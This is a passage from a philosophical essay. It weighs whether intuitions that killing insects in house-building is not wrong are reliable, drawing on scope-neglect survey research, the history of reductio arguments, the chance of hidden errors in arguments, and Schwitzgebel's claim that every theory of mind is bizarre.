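Adelstein thinks people's reactions to insects are unreliable partly because of scope neglect, a failure to respond to the size of a problem. In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, he says people would support spending about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The finding comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, because it expected officials to use surveys to price the damage and wanted to know whether such surveys were accurate.

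The researchers gave people at two shopping malls in Atlanta a questionnaire about waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would keep the birds out. Each person read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and wrote down how much their household would pay for the nets.

| Birds saved | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
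|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson disputed the study's importance. He pointed out that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. A shopper who thought in percentages would have seen little difference between them. A few very large answers also made the means unstable. After trimming the highest and lowest answers, Carson found that people offered more when the nets would save a larger percentage of the birds, though the amounts still did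 not rise at every step.

Carson also reanalysed a later study in which Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud. Their mean payments were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest answers, the means were $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. Carson still thinks the original study should probably count as a case of scope neglect. But after reviewing more than 30 other tests that used separate groups of people, he argues that such surveys do not typically have this problem.

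Kevin Boyle, one of the original researchers, wrote in 2010 that each shopper had seen only one number, whereas buyers in a market can compare what is on offer. Later work has not settled the dispute. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in the Arctic, and the results of their main analysis were ambiguous.

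The bird study therefore gives Adelstein some support. A person who hears that building kills "huge numbers" of insects, with nothing to compare them to, may react much the same to a thousand as to a trillion. Their sense that the insects cannot outweigh a human would then be poor evidence, because it would be about equally strong whether or not there were enough insects to outweigh one.

But the study measured what households would pay, which depends on their budgets as well as on what they think birds are worth. The results also don't show which answers were mistaken, since the shoppers may have offered too little for 200,000 birds or too much for 2,000. Someone who has compared the numbers and still denies that tiny harms add up is rejecting aggregation, not neglecting scope, and an opponent has to argue with them about aggregation.

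### Size and looks

Adelstein adds that we feel no natural empathy for insects because of how they look, and that we would take ants much more seriously if they were 100,000 times bigger and we could watch them thrash. He doesn't test this. In 2019 the biologist Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed 3,500 people online photographs of different organisms and asked them to choose which ones they felt they understood and which they would save. Empathy fell with evolutionary distance from humans, then levelled off at a minimum.

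This fits Adelstein's account, but it also fits the opposite one. Animals more distantly related to us tend to have brains less like ours, so people who feel less for them may partly be responding to real evidence about what those animals can feel. To show that an animal's looks or the disgust it provokes distort people's judgement, an experimenter would have to vary these while keeping the animal's mind the same. The marsupial experiment Fischer cited isolated self-interest this way, because only some participants learned that people hunted the animal for food.

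Adelstein uses a thought experiment to try to remove the effect of insects' appearance on our judgment. He imagines a person surrounded by 100 million beings with human bodies and insect minds, all starving, twitching or bleeding to death, and thinks this person's welfare is obviously not all that matters. But the human bodies also distort our judgment, because a reader who pictures a suffering human face will find it hard not to imagine a human mind behind it. If we reverse the example and imagine a human mind in an ant's body, almost everyone would think it terrible to step on that ant. Together, the two cases suggest that bodies are irrelevant, which Caplan could accept, but they don't settle how much an insect's mind matters.

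We can also doubt the principles that lead to the strange conclusion. People who agree that suffering is equally bad whoever has it are probably thinking of people and dogs. Those who agree that enough small harms outweigh a large one may accept this easily because they don't have to think about any particular number, so scope neglect could make aggregation seem more plausible than it should. Self-interest makes people reluctant to condemn house-building, but endorsing an impartial principle in the abstract requires no sacrifice and may even be flattering.

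Size and looks probably distort verdicts about insects more than the principle that pain is bad, because a person can come to believe that principle by thinking about their own headache, without picturing an ant. Difficulty with large numbers could affect both the verdicts and the principle of aggregation. If someone would have a 0.95 probability of finding aggregation obvious if it were true and a 0.7 probability if it were false, then finding it obvious multiplies the odds that it is true by only about 1.4. Someone who discounts their verdict about building because of bias should also discount how obvious aggregation seems, and may end up less sure of both the verdict and the principle.

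### The rights of brutes

In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, which argued that women are rational beings and should be educated accordingly. Soon afterward Thomas Taylor, a translator of Plato, anonymously published a pamphlet called *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. In this satirical reductio, Taylor pretended to extend the new doctrine of equality by proving that animals are the equals of humans. He left it to a more capable writer to prove the same of vegetables, minerals and even a clod of earth.

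1. If the arguments for women's rights are good, animals have rights too.
2. It is absurd to think that animals have rights.
3. So the arguments for women's rights are not good.

Hardly anyone now accepts the conclusion, but people disagree about where the argument fails. The philosopher Peter Singer, who opened *Animal Liberation* (1975) with Taylor's pamphlet, replied that giving equal consideration to different beings need not mean giving them the same rights. Dogs, unlike women, are unable to vote, so a right to vote would be meaningless for them. Defenders of animal rights also reject the second premise. Taylor's readers ate, rode and worked animals. They would have laughed at the idea of animal rights whether or not animals had any, so their laughter was very weak evidence by the likelihood test.

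Taylor's pamphlet shows that a confident sense of absurdity about who matters can lead people badly wrong, but not how often this happens, because people mostly retell a reductio when history has gone against it. When a reductio succeeds, people tend to forget both the argument and the claim it refuted. For example, hardly anyone quotes the pamphlet's passage on the rights of minerals as a warning, since those rights still seem absurd.

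Memory can exaggerate how often a sense of absurdity is wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 reductios about moral status, the sense of absurdity was right 950 times and wrong 50 times. If people remember half of the failures and 1 percent of the successes, they remember 25 failures and about 10 successes. Failures then make up about 70 percent of the remembered cases but only 5 percent of all cases.

The history of science can mislead in the same way. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, Schwitzgebel (2014) says that Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein supplied compelling evidence for ideas that had seemed crazy. But he also says that academics, and perhaps philosophers especially, overproduce crazy ideas as a plant overproduces seeds, most of which never grow.

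An advocate for insects could answer that we should look only at cases like this one, where the people who find a claim absurd benefit if it is false and know little about the beings it concerns. The sense of absurdity has probably been less reliable in those cases. However, people remember the best-known of them because common opinion turned out to be wrong, so narrowing the sample doesn't remove the bias.

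### Verdicts surer than any premise

The general defence of Moorean arguments is that we are surer of some verdicts than we could be of any philosophical premise. As *One Man's Modus Ponens* points out, a valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. Philosophical premises are usually abstract and general, so a single exception makes them false, whereas a verdict about one case commits us to much less. If someone presented a plausible argument for torturing a child, we would be right to reject it even if we could not find the mistake.

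The essay quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked what we could trust more than our senses, since reason itself grew out of them. It also quotes Caplan's view that people correct common sense only by showing that it conflicts with something even more firmly grounded in common sense. On this view, a philosopher who uses an abstract principle to overturn all our particular judgements removes much of the principle's support.

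Verdicts may also reflect considerations that nobody has yet put into a principle. *Common Sense and Philosophical Method*, an interview in Daily Nous, credits J. L. Austin with the insight that common sense is sensitive to endless differences between cases, which general theories ignore. A builder who senses a moral difference between clearing a site and torturing an animal might be responding to a real difference, even if he cannot say what it is. The interview adds that when common sense and a theory conflict, there is no general rule for deciding which to give up.

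One reply is that the same move can protect any belief. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives an example from Thomas Nagel's review of a book by Alvin Plantinga, who thinks faith can justify a Christian in believing in the resurrection despite the biological evidence against it. Plantinga compares the believer to someone who remembers not committing a crime despite strong evidence that they did. The memory carries weight under the likelihood test because people who commit crimes rarely remember not committing them. A critic will deny that faith passes this test, because people could have faith just as easily if the resurrection had not happened.

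The test also separates torturing a child from building a house. People who condemn the torture have considered its main harm, the child's pain, but most people who approve of building have never considered the harm to insects that is supposed to make it wrong. The Moorean reply is therefore much stronger in the torture case. Caplan, who approves of building and believes that insects feel pain, is again an exception.

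Even an expert's sense of absurdity can be wrong about things far from ordinary experience. The essay quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg on Einstein, who objected in the 1930s that quantum mechanics implied "spooky action at a distance". Einstein thought this was a reductio, but experiments decades later confirmed what he had found absurd. Arguments about ten billion billion insects are also far from ordinary experience, but no experiment can show whether building a house is wrong.

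### Mistakes in the argument

A sense of absurdity may be useful even to someone who doubts their moral intuitions, because it can be a sign of a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, develop a related idea about disasters. When experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability is

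P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the experts' argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake.

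Such mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They also discuss an argument that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, would not turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the case for its safety. They corrected it and still concluded that the risk was tiny.

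Ord and colleagues write about very small probabilities, but we can extend their reasoning to arguments with shocking conclusions. Suppose an argument has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden mistake, and that flawed arguments reach a shocking conclusion half the time. Suppose also that, before seeing the result, we think there is a 1 percent chance that the right answer is shocking. Out of 10,000 such arguments, 9,500 would be sound and give the right answer, which would be shocking in 95 cases. Of the 500 flawed arguments, 250 would reach a shocking conclusion. A shocking conclusion therefore raises the probability of a mistake from 5 percent to 72 percent (250 out of 345).

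The result depends heavily on how likely a shocking answer was to begin with. If we had thought there was a 30 percent chance that the right answer was shocking, the probability of a mistake would rise only to 8 percent. The tenant knows roughly what electricity costs, so she can say with some confidence that a shocking answer is unlikely. Someone who has never thought about how many insects there are, or what they feel, has much less reason to think so. Adelstein's example of the screaming walls illustrates the same point, since the right answers in a strange enough world would be strange too.

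The possibility of error is also a reason to doubt confident dismissals. Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any correction to an extremely low estimate of a disaster's probability will raise it, in reply to the objection that a flaw in the argument could just as well make the disaster less likely. They add that extremely high estimates should come down for the same reason. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts a candidate's chance of winning at more than 999,999,999 in a billion. Anyone who knows only this figure should be much less confident of a win than it implies, because the model might be wrong.

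Someone might have a theory of consciousness that gives bacteria a one-in-a-quintillion chance of being sentient. If they allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the theory is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that bacteria are sentient if it's wrong, they should put the overall chance that bacteria are sentient at about one in a million. Tomasik's argument about bacteria may well contain a mistake, but any argument for ignoring bacteria completely may contain one too.

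A surprising result is also a reason to check the argument, and the doubt should shrink if the argument survives. Ord and colleagues recommend getting other people to repeat the calculations and looking for independent arguments with the same conclusion. They give as a model a 2008 study of whether a collider could create a dangerous black hole. The study offers three arguments for its conclusion, so the conclusion still has support if one of them is flawed. The case against killing insects has some of this strength, because one version adds up their suffering and another relies on individual rights. A mistake about how to add up suffering would not affect the version based on rights. But both versions assume that insects are sentient, so a mistake about that would undermine both.

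### When every rival is absurd

Someone who rejects a theory because of its absurd consequences usually needs another theory, which may have absurd consequences too. Comparing a conclusion only with its denial can therefore make the denial look safer than it is. Schwitzgebel argues that every well-developed theory of how the mind relates to the physical world has absurd consequences. He calls a view "bizarre" if most people without special training are confident, even if only implicitly, that it is false, and "crazy" if, in addition, the evidence does not compel us to believe it.

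Materialists, who think everything is physical, have trouble explaining what pain is. If it is a particular state of the human brain, a Martian with a different sort of body could not feel it, even if he screamed. If it is any state that results from damage and leads to avoidance, a huge network of beer cans and wire, powered by windmills, could be in pain. On the same view, a man could not be in pain if his state resulted from moderate exercise and only made him snap his fingers and think about mathematics.

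The philosopher David Lewis tried to avoid both problems by saying that pain is the state that *normally* has those causes and effects in a given population. Schwitzgebel's later book, *The Weirdness of the World*, describes how, on this view, a tyrant in pain could kill nearly everyone in whom his brain state works as pain and spare a minority in whom it works as a tickle. His pain would then become a tickle, although nothing inside him had changed.

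The alternatives to materialism seem no less absurd. Dualists, who believe in immaterial souls, have to say which animals have them. If only humans do, and experience requires a soul, dogs feel nothing. If everything has a soul, so does a lone hydrogen atom. A sharp line between animals with souls and animals without them might separate toads from frogs, and if souls come in degrees, it is hard to understand what half a soul would be. Idealists deny that there is a material world. David Chalmers, who looks for a compromise, tentatively favours a view on which even thermostats have experiences, or something close to them.

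Schwitzgebel considers three explanations for this pattern. The first is that philosophers find common-sense theories too dull to develop, but at least a few people should still have wanted one. The second is that a common-sense theory exists and nobody has found it yet, which he thinks is wishful thinking. The third, which he prefers, is that common sense is inconsistent about such matters, so no consistent theory can agree with all of it. Even Thomas Reid, the 18th-century philosopher of common sense, attributed immaterial souls to vegetables and held that physical objects never really cause anything.

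If Schwitzgebel is right, a bizarre consequence cannot refute a theory of mind by itself, because the true theory has one too. We are then almost certain to find something absurd in a theory whether it is true or false, so finding it doesn't change the odds that the theory is true. Tononi accepted a bizarre consequence when he agreed that a large grid of logic gates would be conscious, but a critic who prefers another theory has to show that the other theory does better.

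Absurdity can still help to rank the theories. Suppose someone has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three rival theories. If all three are equally absurd, the credences don't change. If the third is so much more absurd that its weight relative to the others should fall to a tenth of what it was, the credences become 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02, so the first two gain credence even though both are still absurd. Schwitzgebel accepts rankings of this kind, based partly on common sense. He gives almost no credence to the view that people have souls for exactly seventeen minutes on their eighteenth birthday, but he doubts that materialism or any of its main rivals deserves a credence much above 50 percent.

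It is less clear that Sebo was right to suggest, in defending the rebugnant conclusion, that all moral theories are in the same position. But the replies to the house argument do have strange consequences. Huemer used the example of a drugged patient to show this for Caplan's theory, and Lohmar used the example of a superior species to show it for the principle that limits aggregation. Someone choosing between these replies and the claim that building a house is gravely wrong cannot reject any of them just for being absurd, and has to judge which is the least absurd.

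Some people will decline to choose, as Reid often did when he found no answer in common sense. They can keep their verdicts about houses, cats and drugged patients, and suppose that the true principle has exceptions nobody has stated yet. They avoid every strange theory, but they have no principle for judging new cases, such as how many insects a builder may kill.
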